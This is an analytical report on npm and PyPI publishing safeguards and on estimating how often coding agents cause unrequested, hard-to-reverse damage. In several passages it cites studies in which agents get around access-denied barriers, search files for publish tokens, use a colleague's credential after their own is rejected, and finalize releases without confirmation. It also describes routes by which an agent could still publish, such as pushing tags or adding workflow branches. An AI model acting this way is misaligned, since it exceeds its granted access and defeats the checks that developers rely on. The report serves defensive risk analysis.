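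The true rate among npm maintainers is probably lower than 80%, because people who care about security are more likely to answer a survey about it. Even a random sample of 75 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Still, the gap between 9% and 80% is too large for those problems to explain easily. npm's requirement can't explain the whole increase either. Only 21 respondents had more than a million downloads a month across all their packages, so most were well below the threshold of a million a week. Some may have had to enroll because enough other packages depended on theirs, but many probably enrolled by choice.

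PyPI (2025) reports that more than 52% of its active users have "non-phishable" 2FA, meaning hardware keys or passkeys. PyPI requires some form of 2FA from everyone, so the rest presumably use codes from an app. PyPI now also makes those users confirm certain logins by email, because attackers can use a fake login page to steal a code.

These figures all describe how people log in, which an agent with a stored publish token never has to do.

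### How a publish token bypasses 2FA

On npm, the usual stored credential is a granular access token. The word "granular" refers to the limits its owner can set on it. GitHub's *General availability of granular access token on npm* (2023) lists restrictions to particular packages, to certain internet addresses and to reading or writing, along with an expiration date. A token can let an agent publish like this:

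1. A developer logs in to npm with a password and a hardware key.
2. The developer creates a token with write access and selects "Bypass 2FA" so that it will work on a build server.
3. The developer also saves the token in npm's configuration file on a laptop, perhaps to test the release script.
4. Three weeks later, an agent on that laptop runs `npm publish`. The npm client reads the token from the file and sends it with the package.
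5. npm checks that the token is valid, covers this package and may skip 2FA. It then publishes the new version.

The hardware key worked as intended in step 1 and wasn't used again. If the developer had restricted the token to the build server's internet address, npm would have rejected the upload in step 5. Restricting it to the office network wouldn't have helped, because the agent was running on the developer's laptop.

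Shai-Hulud, a self-replicating worm, exploited this weakness to spread through npm in September 2025. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes how such malware searches the local machine for tokens and uses them to infect more packages.

A coding agent that hits a login error may search the same files without bad intent, as the agent in Anthropic's incident log did. The worm found enough usable tokens on developers' machines to spread, so the example above is plausible, although the worm's spread doesn't show what share of developers keep such tokens there.

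### How npm has restricted these tokens

After the worm, GitHub planned to let maintainers publish only from their own machine with 2FA, with a token that lasts seven days, or through trusted publishing, in which a build workflow gets a short-lived credential. GitHub also promised to remove the option to bypass 2FA for local publishing and to block publishing with tokens by default.

GitHub first limited how long tokens last. From October 2025, new write tokens expired after seven days by default instead of 30, but owners could choose up to 90, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). The 90-day maximum was much looser than the plan, though there had previously been none. In November, GitHub made new write tokens require 2FA by default. Owners could turn on a bypass, which GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) describes as an option for automated builds.

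The December changes probably did the most to restrict agents on laptops. Before then, logging in to npm from a terminal could leave behind a long-lived publishing token. Logging in now starts a two-hour session, and npm requires the second factor each time someone publishes during it. GitHub also revoked all "classic" tokens, an older kind that gave broad access to an account (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025).

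New packages have required 2FA by default since the same month, while existing ones kept their settings. The September plan was to also block tokens that bypass 2FA on new packages by default, but the announcement doesn't mention this. An agent with such a token may therefore still be able to publish a release of a package created in 2026.

npm write tokens last at most 90 days, which helps protect against forgotten credentials. Because classic tokens are gone, any npm write token that still worked in early October 2026 must have been created in July or later. AWS access keys have no such limit, so a key from 2022 left on an old laptop may still work.

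Until last summer, someone with an npm token that bypasses 2FA could use it to create another before it expired. An agent trying to repair an expiring login could in principle have done the same. GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that it would first stop these bypass tokens from managing accounts and later stop them from publishing directly. The first change was in force by July 31. GitHub says that creating a token, adding a maintainer or changing access to a package now requires an interactive 2FA check.

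An agent with a bypass token can publish to a package that accepts such tokens. If the package refuses them, the agent can't use the token to turn that rule off before publishing, though it could often turn off deletion protection before deleting something.

On September 18, GitHub also began letting maintainers create tokens that can only submit a release, which a maintainer must then approve with 2FA. npm rejects an ordinary `npm publish` with one of these tokens, even if its owner has also selected the bypass. But existing tokens can still publish directly, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), so the new kind protects only maintainers who switch.

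InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that GitHub's automatic changes are moderate, while the strongest protections remain optional. That seems right for the 2026 changes, but the two-hour sessions introduced in December 2025 were automatic and fairly strong.

### What an agent could do in October 2026

The outcome of `npm publish` depends on which credential the agent has:

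| Credential | Maximum lifetime | Result of `npm publish` |
|---|---|---|
| Login session | 2 hours | npm asks for the second proof |
| Write token with default settings | 90 days | npm asks for the second proof |
| Write token that bypasses 2FA | 90 days | npm publishes the new version |
| Stage-only token | 90 days | npm rejects the command |

According to npm's draft documentation, the strictest package setting, which refuses stored tokens, overrides the two-factor bypass. This setting is the simplest protection for maintainers who can do without tokens, because it works even if they have forgotten which tokens exist and where they saved them.

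When npm requires a second factor, an agent usually needs the developer's help. The request resembles a coding agent's permission dialog, but the agent's settings can't turn it off. It also appears only for sensitive actions, so developers have less reason to approve it out of habit. It should work well against a release nobody asked for, but it does little to stop a bad release that the developer did ask for, because they expect the request and will probably approve it without inspecting the package again.

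An agent might also find recovery codes, which people save in case they lose their phone or key and can use instead of the second proof. npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone uses a recovery code or changes the account's email address. In September 2026, GitHub extended the hold after recovery code use to all accounts.

InfoQ reports a dispute over whether a 72-hour hold is long enough. One critic had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which would have let him reset the author's password. He argued that a three-day hold would have made no difference. His objection is strong for abandoned accounts, which nobody is watching. But an agent normally works for someone who is using the computer that day, so three days should usually be enough for that person to notice the agent's mistake.

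An agent can change what users install without publishing a new version. npm packages have tags that point to particular versions, and `npm install` normally fetches the one tagged `latest`. If an agent moved this tag to an unfinished test version already on the registry, everyone who installed the package without naming a version could get the test version.

Stage-only tokens can still move tags and mark versions as deprecated, so GitHub advises protecting them as carefully as any other write token. Maintainers who had switched to trusted publishing still had to keep a token just to manage tags until September 30, when GitHub began letting build workflows do this with short-lived credentials (*Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026). Maintainers have to turn on this option and delete the old token themselves, and tokens can still move tags.

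The share of maintainers with a bypass token where an agent could find it would be more informative than any 2FA enrollment rate. npm has no record of what is on people's laptops, but it could count active bypass tokens and the packages that refuse them. Both counts would matter much less if GitHub meets its January 2027 target for ending direct publishing with bypass tokens. An agent with such a token could then submit a release, but nobody could install it until a maintainer approved it with 2FA. Maintainers could still use trusted publishing to let a build workflow publish directly, without a person's approval.

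## Trusted publishing, attestations and staged releases

Trusted publishing lets a build workflow release a package without a stored publish token. A maintainer tells the registry which workflow may publish, and the registry gives that workflow a credential that lasts a few minutes. If a project releases this way and has deleted its tokens, an agent that searches the maintainer's laptop for a publish credential won't find one. But it may still be able to start the workflow with the GitHub login it uses to push code.

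PyPI pioneered trusted publishing in April 2023. Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks* quotes GitHub's list of registries that followed: RubyGems in December 2023, crates.io and npm in July 2025, and NuGet in September 2025.

### How a trusted upload works

npm's *Trusted publishers* and Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describe the process on npm. For a package whose code is on GitHub, it goes like this:

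1. The maintainer logs in to npm and registers the GitHub account, the repository and the name of the workflow file, such as `publish.yml`. The form also has an optional field for a GitHub environment, which can impose extra conditions on a job, such as a reviewer's approval.
2. When a new version is ready, the maintainer pushes a tag such as `v2.1.0`. GitHub starts the workflow on one of its own machines, which builds and tests the package.
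3. The workflow runs `npm publish`. The npm client detects that it is running inside a supported build service and obtains a signed identity token from GitHub, which names the repository and the workflow.
4. The client sends this token to npm, which compares it with the details the maintainer registered.
5. If they match, npm returns a publish credential that expires within minutes, and the client uses it to upload the new version.

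The exchange uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity to another service. It doesn't work on a laptop, because GitHub issues OIDC tokens only to running workflows. If an agent runs `npm publish` on a developer's machine, the client instead uses any ordinary npm credential it finds there.

### Attestations inform users after the release

When a workflow in a public GitHub or GitLab repository uses trusted publishing to release a public package, the npm client attaches an attestation by default. An attestation is a signed record of which workflow and source code produced a release. The attestation for undici, a JavaScript library, lists the repository `nodejs/undici`, the file `release.yml` and the branch `main`.

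Users can check attestations, but attestations don't stop anyone from publishing, because npm also accepts uploads without them. Users of pnpm, an alternative client for installing npm packages, can turn on a setting that refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than it was for an earlier release of the same package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with this setting turned on.

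The setting would catch few of the bad releases an agent might publish with a stored token. It works only if the package previously had attestations or trusted publishing, and Santos-Grueiro found that only 17.5% of 1,654 compromised npm packages did. It also can't distinguish an agent's mistake from a legitimate release that a maintainer published by hand. In a test on the 1,000 most downloaded packages, 16 failed to install with the setting on, and one genuine security fix caused 14 of those failures.

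Waiting before installing new releases seems to work better. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks and found that half were gone within about three hours. A strict rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41. The rule would also give a maintainer a day to notice a release that an agent published by mistake, although people may take longer to report a broken package than a malicious one.

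A valid attestation is weak evidence of a release's quality. If an agent breaks the build script and the registered workflow then publishes an empty package, users will get that package with an attestation that correctly records which workflow produced it. The record does make the cause easier to trace.

An attestation doesn't guarantee that outsiders can reproduce the package from its source. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was identical to the published package apart from packaging details and known non-executable content. On npm, they matched about 53% of the packages with attestations and 27% of those without.

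Most of that gap reflects which projects publish attestations, since those projects apparently have tidier builds to begin with. When Solarin and colleagues ignored the attestations and found the same packages' source code by other means, the match rate on npm fell by only 1.5 percentage points. On the other three registries, using the attestations changed the rate by between −0.9 and +3.6 points. Common causes of a failed match include a newer version of a build tool and files that the workflow generated, so a failed match isn't evidence of tampering.

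### What PyPI's figures measure

PyPI has the best public data on trusted publishing because it has recorded each file's upload method since early 2024. PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* reports that about 10% of files came through trusted publishers in February 2024 and over 25% in October 2025. According to PyPI, the share for all of 2025 was over 20%, and more than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing by the end of the year.

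Trusted publishing has grown, but it hasn't reduced the number of files uploaded to PyPI by other methods. Total uploads rose from 241,000 files a month to 377,000. Trusted uploads therefore rose from about 24,000 a month to at least 94,000, and the rest probably grew from about 217,000 to about 280,000. PyPI may well receive more files by stored token now than it did before trusted publishing became popular.

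The share of projects is much lower than the share of files. PyPI had roughly 929,000 packages in August 2026, so 50,000 projects come to about 5%. But the 50,000 count is from eight months earlier, and PyPI gained more than 130,000 projects in 2025, so the share at the end of that year was probably closer to 6%.

Much of the gap probably comes from dormant projects, which lower the rate per project, and from frequent automated releases, which raise the rate per file. Some projects also upload many files per release, because a Python package with compiled code often needs a separate file for each operating system and Python version.

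In a hypothetical registry of 100 projects, 60 upload nothing all year, 35 upload six files each with a token, and five upload 14 files each through trusted publishing. Trusted publishing accounts for 5% of all projects, 12.5% of active projects and 25% of files. The share of active projects would be the most useful figure for estimating what an agent will encounter, but PyPI doesn't publish it.

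Santos-Grueiro provides a rough substitute. He drew four samples, of 145, 295, 375 and 366 packages, from npm, PyPI, Maven Central, crates.io and RubyGems. Every package had at least four releases between April 2024 and early September 2026, which excludes dormant projects. The three later samples combined popular packages with others drawn more or less at random.

| PyPI measure | Share |
|---|---|
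| Projects using trusted publishing, end of 2025 | 5% to 6% |
| Files uploaded by trusted publishers, 2025 | over 20% |
| Files uploaded by trusted publishers, October 2025 | over 25% |
| Regularly updated packages drawn roughly at random, with an attestation | 20% to 32% |
| Popular, regularly updated packages with an attestation | 40% to 53% |

The ranges in the last two rows span the three samples. Each group had only 30 to 50 packages, so the individual rates are imprecise. Attestations are also an imperfect measure of trusted publishing, because 17% of PyPI uploads in 2025 had an attestation while more than 20% came through trusted publishers. Still, an agent working on a popular Python package has a far higher than 5% chance of encountering trusted publishing.

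### npm, crates.io and packages that refuse tokens

GitHub doesn't seem to have published the share of npm packages or uploads that use trusted publishing. Santos-Grueiro found an attestation on at least one release of 43% of the npm packages in the first three samples. That figure doesn't measure trusted publishing, because maintainers could already attach attestations to token uploads before npm offered it. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), maintainers who use trusted publishing no longer need to request an attestation with a special option. Some trusted uploads, such as those from private repositories, still have no attestation.

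The 43% is a share of packages because a share of releases would have been close to meaningless. In each of those three samples, three packages accounted for between 59.8% and 70.9% of all npm releases. The rate per release would be at least 59.8% if only those three used trusted publishing, and at most 40.2% if every package except those three did. PyPI's file counts cover the whole registry, so a few busy projects can distort them much less.

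Registry-wide rates are much lower than the rates in these samples. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of each package in four registries around May 2026 and found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. For crates.io, which doesn't offer attestations, they instead counted releases with a record of trusted publishing. Their study included all 5,206 such crates (Rust packages) and all 1,799 attested packages from RubyGems.

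These counts don't quite fit the percentages. 5,206 is about 1.6% of the August 2026 package total for crates.io, and 1,799 is about 0.9% of the total for RubyGems, both below the study's minimum of 2.0%. The later date of the totals explains some of the difference for crates.io, but it can hardly explain why the RubyGems share is about half the minimum. Perhaps the researchers started from a shorter list of packages. Either way, only about 2% of all crates had their latest version released through trusted publishing, compared with 13% of the crates in Santos-Grueiro's first three samples.

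The only figures on how many projects refuse token uploads also come from crates.io. Santos-Grueiro found that 18 of 26 sampled crates with a trusted publisher, or 69%, rejected token uploads altogether. With so few crates, the true rate among similar projects could be from about 50% to 83%. If 69% of all crates with a trusted publisher rejected tokens, they would make up a little over 1% of the registry.

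After adopting trusted publishing, those 26 crates used a token for only 3 of their 519 releases. The eight that still accepted tokens could probably have turned them off with little inconvenience.

npm's strictest package setting also refuses tokens, but no public figure shows how many packages use it. Despite GitHub's plan to make it the default, npm's documentation still tells maintainers to select it themselves after they set up trusted publishing, so many have probably never done so.

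### Two ways an agent can still publish

A project that uses trusted publishing may still accept stored tokens. npm, for example, accepts trusted uploads alongside token-based and manual ones. In its documentation, npm advises maintainers to set up a trusted publisher, check that it works, then block tokens and revoke the old ones. A maintainer who stops after checking that it works can already publish releases, so they have little reason to go back and disable the tokens.

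npm's 90-day limit on write tokens will eventually close this gap unless the maintainer renews them. Some had good reason to. Until September 2026, each package could have only one trusted workflow, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers had to use workarounds or keep a long-lived token for releases that workflow couldn't handle. npm now allows ten per package.

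An agent can also publish without a registry credential by starting the workflow. In npm's sample configuration, pushing any tag that begins with `v` triggers a release, so `git push origin v2.1.0` is enough to publish. An agent asked to "finish off version 2.1" could reasonably treat pushing the tag as part of the job. A branch rule on `main` doesn't cover tags, which need a separate rule. In projects that release automatically after every merge, an agent that merges a pull request also publishes a new version.

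An agent can also change the workflow, as it can with a cloud deployment pipeline. npm's form has fields for a repository and a workflow filename but not for a branch, so an agent could push a new branch with a version of `publish.yml` that runs on every push, and npm would presumably accept the upload. Required review on `main` wouldn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't change `main`. An agent is much less likely to do this by mistake than to push a tag, but an attacker who has hijacked the agent might do it deliberately. Naming an environment in npm's form and having GitHub restrict that environment to the main branch would help.

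Attackers have used both routes. In 2024, they published two malicious versions of ultralytics, a Python package, through the project's own workflow, then uploaded two more with an old token that nobody had revoked. On npm, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers released through the projects' own trusted publishers. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a recent case in which the compromised package had valid provenance, npm's name for an attestation.

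Refusing tokens would have stopped all 20 of the reconstructed malicious releases that attackers published with just a stolen token, but none of the other 21, for which they had taken over a maintainer's whole account. An agent that finds a publish token on a laptop is in the same position as the attackers who had only a token.

### Critics of trusted publishing

Bloom Security found that npm identified a trusted repository only by its name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename, and publish the package. GitHub retires the names of some heavily copied repositories, but Bloom still counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package. The malicious release would have had a valid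 attestation naming the attacker's repository.

GitHub told Help Net Security that it had fixed the problem. A new configuration now expires unless the maintainer publishes with it within 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say in its statement whether this also protects configurations that had already been used to publish before the change. An agent wouldn't exploit this flaw by accident, but it could have made it possible for somebody else to do so by renaming or deleting a repository while tidying up.

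The flaw also undercuts GitHub's strongest claim for trusted publishing, made in its 2025 announcement, that the method uses credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". npm would have issued a credential to the wrong repository, so Bloom didn't need to steal one. Attackers who control the workflow that receives a credential don't need to reuse it either, because a few minutes is enough time to publish a package.

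In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub engineers Ose and Steindler (2026) have since described the year's changes more modestly, as ways to disrupt attack techniques and limit their impact.

Some maintainers object to the extra work instead. One developer wrote on philna.sh (2026) that setting up each package individually would be "a huge hassle" for anyone with a lot of them. In *How To Publish To NPM From GitHub Actions*, a maintainer with more than 400 packages hates the idea of entering a 2FA code for every release. In February 2026, GitHub introduced bulk configuration for trusted publishing, which largely answers the first complaint. The second is harder to answer, because requiring a person to take part in each release is what would stop an agent.

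### Staged publishing and the human approval step

Staged publishing keeps the automation but adds human approval before release. It became generally available on May 22, 2026, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). A workflow, a developer or an agent runs `npm stage publish`, which uploads the finished package to a queue where nobody can install it. A maintainer can download and inspect the package, then approve it with 2FA on npm's website or in the command-line client.

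Uploading to the queue doesn't require 2FA, so an agent can do everything except approve the release. If it runs `npm stage approve`, npm requires the second factor. A workflow can't approve a release either, because npm doesn't accept its OIDC identity for that command.

An agent can still make small changes to the registry without approval. If it stages a package that doesn't exist yet, npm publishes a placeholder under that name, as npm's *Staged publishing* explains. Staging also reserves the version number, so nobody can publish another `2.1.0` while the agent's `2.1.0` is in the queue.

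Staging helps only if the agent can't publish directly. A maintainer can limit a trusted workflow to staging, and npm then rejects an ordinary `npm publish` from it. But if a package has several trusted configurations, npm accepts an upload that matches any of them, so a release can skip approval if even one old configuration allows direct publishing.

The default now favors staging, but only for new configurations:

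- Those from before May 20, 2026 continue to publish directly.
- Those from between May 20 and September 3 do whatever the maintainer chose.
- Those created since September 3 can only stage releases unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing.

Projects that adopted trusted publishing in its first ten months on npm therefore have to change their settings to get the protection. npm doesn't let maintainers edit the registered details of an existing configuration. To change those details, they have to delete the configuration and create a new one, according to npm's documentation.

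The next table assumes that an agent has a developer's GitHub login and an npm token that bypasses 2FA, and that it can start the release workflow.

| Package settings | Agent runs `npm publish` on the laptop | Agent starts the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trusted publishing, tokens accepted | npm publishes | npm publishes |
| Direct trusted publishing, tokens refused | npm rejects it | npm publishes |
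| Stage-only trusted publishing, tokens accepted | npm publishes | Release waits for approval |
| Stage-only trusted publishing, tokens refused | npm rejects it | Release waits for approval |

Only the combination in the last row reliably prevents this agent from publishing a release without a person's approval. npm recommends it as the most secure setup. The third row will offer nearly the same protection if GitHub meets its January 2027 target for ending direct publishing with bypass tokens. Even then, the second row will let an agent release anything through the workflow. The agent cannot use its token to change the settings in any of the four cases, because npm requires 2FA for that.

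Maintainers may still approve a broken release if they were expecting a release, as they might with any 2FA prompt. npm is gradually introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 package versions with one 2FA check, so somebody with 400 packages could need as few as four checks. This probably adds to the risk, because hardly anyone will inspect 100 packages before approving them.

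Once a maintainer has staged one release, pnpm's optional check may refuse later releases that aren't staged, because since version 11.5 it has ranked staged releases above other trusted ones. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this ranking caused five of the seven new installation failures under a later version of pnpm. Maintainers therefore have a reason to stage every release or none. No source here gives the share of npm packages that use staged publishing.

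Maintainers on other registries can get part of this protection from GitHub by registering an environment with the trusted publisher and requiring someone to approve each job that uses it. However, that approval happens on GitHub, where the agent may be logged in as the developer. If the developer can approve the job, the agent may be able to as well.

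## What the rates imply for an agent in a typical environment

Whether npm releases an agent's package depends on several settings and on which credential the agent has. The same goes for a deleted database or an overwritten branch. An adoption rate covers only one of these conditions, and a simple product shows where it fits:

lasting losses per year = attempts × permitted × unblocked × unrecoverable

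- Attempts are destructive requests that nobody asked for and that reach the service. If a permission dialog stops a request on the laptop, it doesn't count.
- Permitted is the share of attempts for which the agent's credential has the necessary permission.
- Unblocked is the share of permitted attempts that no server-side guardrail refuses.
- Unrecoverable is the share of completed requests whose damage nobody can reverse.

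Multiplying the result by the average cost of a loss gives the expected harm. The adoption data are mostly useful for estimating the unblocked share, through the rates for branch protection, deletion protection and publishing controls. The rates for versioning and backups help estimate the unrecoverable share, and surveys of credentials give a rough idea of the permitted share. The number of attempts has to come from research on how agents behave.

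### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are assumptions. Suppose a developer runs 200 agent sessions a month, and one session in 1,000 includes a destructive request. That makes 2,400 sessions and 2.4 destructive attempts a year. To isolate the effect of guardrails, suppose also that the credential permits everything and there are no backups. If guardrails cover 30% of the attempts, 1.68 a year get through (2.4 × 0.7). If they cover 90%, 0.24 a year get through.

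If losses happen independently at a steady average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of losses in that year.

| Coverage | Expected losses per year | Chance of a loss, if each request hits a random resource | Chance of a loss, if each developer has full protection or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.68 | 81% | 64% |
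| 90% | 0.24 | 21% | 9% |

The 81% and 21% figures were calculated as if every wrong request hits a different, randomly chosen database. But if a developer has a single production database, every wrong request hits that same database, which either has deletion protection or doesn't. At 30% coverage, 70% of such developers have no protection, and each of them has a 91% chance of a loss (1 − e^(−2.4)), so the average across all developers with one database is 64%. This is probably the better model for databases, since most developers work with only a few.

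Backups enter the product the same way guardrails do. If they could reverse half the losses, the expected number of lasting losses would fall from 1.68 to 0.84, and the chance of at least one from 81% to 57%. A narrower credential that permitted only half the requests would reduce lasting losses by the same amount. It would also prevent outages from the blocked requests, which backups don't.

### How often agents do unrequested damage

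*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement from real use, covering 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and to grade the damage. Of 16,118 episodes, the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse in 1,361 and hard to reverse in 11. In one of the 11, an agent finalized a release without confirmation.

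That is 0.53 hard-to-reverse episodes per 1,000 sessions. With only 11 cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.0.

The rate of 0.53 per 1,000 sessions can't simply replace the assumed rate, because it counts only damage that got past whatever permissions, guardrails and backups were in place. Multiplying it by a guardrail rate would count the guardrails twice. At 0.53 per 1,000 sessions, the developer in the example could expect about 1.3 hard-to-reverse episodes a year, with a 72% chance of at least one.

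The measurement gives a minimum for the number of attempts, since there must have been at least as many attempts as losses. But some of the 11 episodes may not have involved a server. Five affected external systems, four affected the state of the project, and two affected code or the working environment. The five that affected external systems alone come to 0.24 per 1,000 sessions. One attempt per 1,000 sessions therefore seems a reasonable assumption, though it could easily be too low.

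The severity grading is a larger source of error than the small count. The model graded severity correctly only 64% of the time on a sample that experts also labelled. If 1% of the "easily reversed" episodes were actually hard to reverse, the count of hard-to-reverse episodes would more than double. Tang and colleagues also couldn't see damage that developers repaired without mentioning it in the chat. Their sessions come from people who shared their logs publicly, so they underrepresent private company work, where production databases are presumably more common.

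The same study found that 7.8% of damaging episodes with command-line agents affected external systems, compared with 1.6% for agents built into code editors, so server-side guardrails probably matter more for command-line agents. It also found that after a session with a problem of any kind, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. If losses cluster too, the Poisson formula overstates the chance of at least one loss in a year and understates the chance of several.

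Other 2026 figures look much worse, mainly because they count something different. In the benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents made unrequested changes to their environment in up to 53% of runs on system tasks. These changes include installing a package and running `git checkout`, which usually do no lasting harm.

Anthropic studied only sessions that its safety system had already flagged. It found unrequested harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its automated classifier. Anthropic doesn't publish how often the system flags sessions. If it flags one in 100, the 6.3% becomes 0.63 per 1,000 sessions, close to the rate from Tang and colleagues' data. If it flags one in 1,000, the rate is 0.063 per 1,000.

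Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. But its example is sending an email to a customer, which the user may well have wanted. Lists of accidents don't give an accident rate either. The security company Adversa AI describes nine destructive incidents from 2025 and 2026 but doesn't count the sessions without one.

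The rate also depends heavily on the model and its instructions. OpenAI, which makes Codex, tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. Neither model took a destructive action when given a policy on when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI gives no absolute rate for these flags, but the ratio suggests that figures from sessions before May 2026 may already be too high for the newest models.

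Developers don't seem to filter out many of the remaining attempts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 70% of surveyed developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to exist only because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more carelessly.

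### What happens after a refusal

The product does nothing more after it blocks a request, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task. OpenAI tested this by starting tasks just after the agent had hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

In the worst case, the agent's credential can switch off every guardrail and every workaround succeeds. Coverage of 90% would then stop only 32% of Sol's destructive requests (0.9 × 0.36), slightly more than 30% coverage would stop if Sol accepted every refusal. For Astra, 90% coverage would stop 73%. Real results should be better, because OpenAI's barriers were mostly low-stakes and an agent that tries to get around those won't necessarily turn off deletion protection on a production database.

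An agent may also respond to a refusal by using someone else's credential. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) continued 100 real coding sessions from some point onward, with a language model playing the user. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to push its work, the server rejected the agent's credential, and a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model.

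The permitted share therefore depends on every credential within reach, not just the developer's own. Agents can also bring credentials within reach. For example, an agent in Anthropic's incident log uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. But the result also supports narrow credentials, because the agents did not use a working alternative within reach at least 94% of the time.

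### Combining guardrails without assuming independence

Most environments have several guardrails, and published rates rarely show how much they overlap. Multiplying the rates assumes that teams choose each guardrail independently, which is unlikely. Without that assumption, the rates still give limits, as long as they all describe the same population:

- The share that lacks at least one guardrail is at least 1 minus the smallest rate, because everyone without the rarest guardrail lacks at least that one.
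- The share that lacks all of them is at most 1 minus the largest rate, because nobody with the most common guardrail lacks them all.
- The share that lacks all of them is at least 1 minus the sum of the rates, or zero if that is negative. It is this low only when no one has two guardrails.

Orca Security found versioning disabled in 71% of organizations and backup disabled for critical storage in 51%. If the other organizations have these controls, the adoption rates are 29% and 49%. At least 71% of organizations lack at least one of the two, and between 22% and 51% lack both. If the two gaps were independent, 36% would lack both. The real figure is probably higher, because a team that remembers one control is more likely to remember the other.

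The share of teams exposed depends on what the agent might do. If it deletes files, a team can recover them from either versioning or a backup, so only teams that lack both are exposed. If it might delete a database or overwrite a branch, each action needs its own guardrail, so teams that lack at least one are exposed.

Even the Orca Security example counts organizations rather than buckets. An organization with one bucket that lacks versioning and another that lacks a backup would count as lacking both, even if every file had some protection.

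These formulas can't combine rates measured for different kinds of items. About 31% of S3 buckets had versioning, 14% of npm repositories had some branch protection, and 2.3% of organizations had a data perimeter in an SCP. No single item could have or lack all three protections, because they apply to buckets, repositories and organizations respectively. To combine such rates, a researcher would have to sample developers, list everything their credentials can reach, and record the settings on each item.

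Converting a rate from one unit to another, such as from buckets to developers, also requires knowing how the settings cluster. If each developer's agent can reach five buckets and 31% of all buckets have versioning, the share of developers with versioning on all five could be anything from zero to 31%. It would be 0.3% if each bucket's setting were independent of the others.

### Whether agents run where guardrails are rarest

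Average adoption rates would understate the risk if agents worked mostly in unprotected repositories. There is some evidence that they do from `.cursorrules` files, which hold a project's standing instructions for Cursor. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) found these files in 11,427 public repositories, of which 68.5% had a single contributor and 3.4% had more than ten. About 41% of the files appeared within a day of the repository's creation, when few people would have set up branch rules.

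These repositories are probably less protected than average, since a lone maintainer can't usefully require review. But Sun and colleagues didn't check for branch protection. They also had no comparison group, and most public repositories may have a single contributor whether or not anyone uses Cursor on them.

Rule files also don't show everywhere that agents work. Cursor declared this format outdated in February 2025, and the study covers no private code. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which studied the adoption of coding agents on GitHub, acknowledges that some agent activity can't currently be detected.

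Counting repositories also gives small projects too much weight. In Sun and colleagues' data, 62.5% of the repositories had 50 commits or fewer, but the average was 213.7 commits, so the small ones held at most 15% of all commits (0.625 × 50 ÷ 213.7). Most of the recorded work was in larger repositories, though some of it was done before the rule files were added.

Sun and colleagues suggest that many of the small repositories were "toy projects", created to try out Cursor or for education. If an agent overwrites a branch in one of these, the owner might lose an afternoon's work, so missing guardrails there add almost nothing to the expected harm, however common they are.

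That is convincing for the repository itself, but less so for everything else the developer's credentials can reach. An agent working on a toy project can inherit the same tokens as one working on the company's main product. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agent was working on something less important than the database it deleted.

### Three environments

The three estimates below give the share of destructive requests that the server would refuse on the first attempt when the agent's credential permits the action. They are judgments based on the closest available data.

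| Environment | Request | Nearest measured rate | Estimated share refused | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone open-source maintainer | Force push to `main` | 14% of npm repositories have some branch protection | 3% to 15% | Moderate |
| Startup that creates its AWS databases from code | Delete the production database | 31% of S3 buckets have versioning | 10% to 40% | Low |
| Large company with central AWS policies | Delete a production database | 2.3% of organizations have a data perimeter in an SCP | 30% to 80% | Very low |

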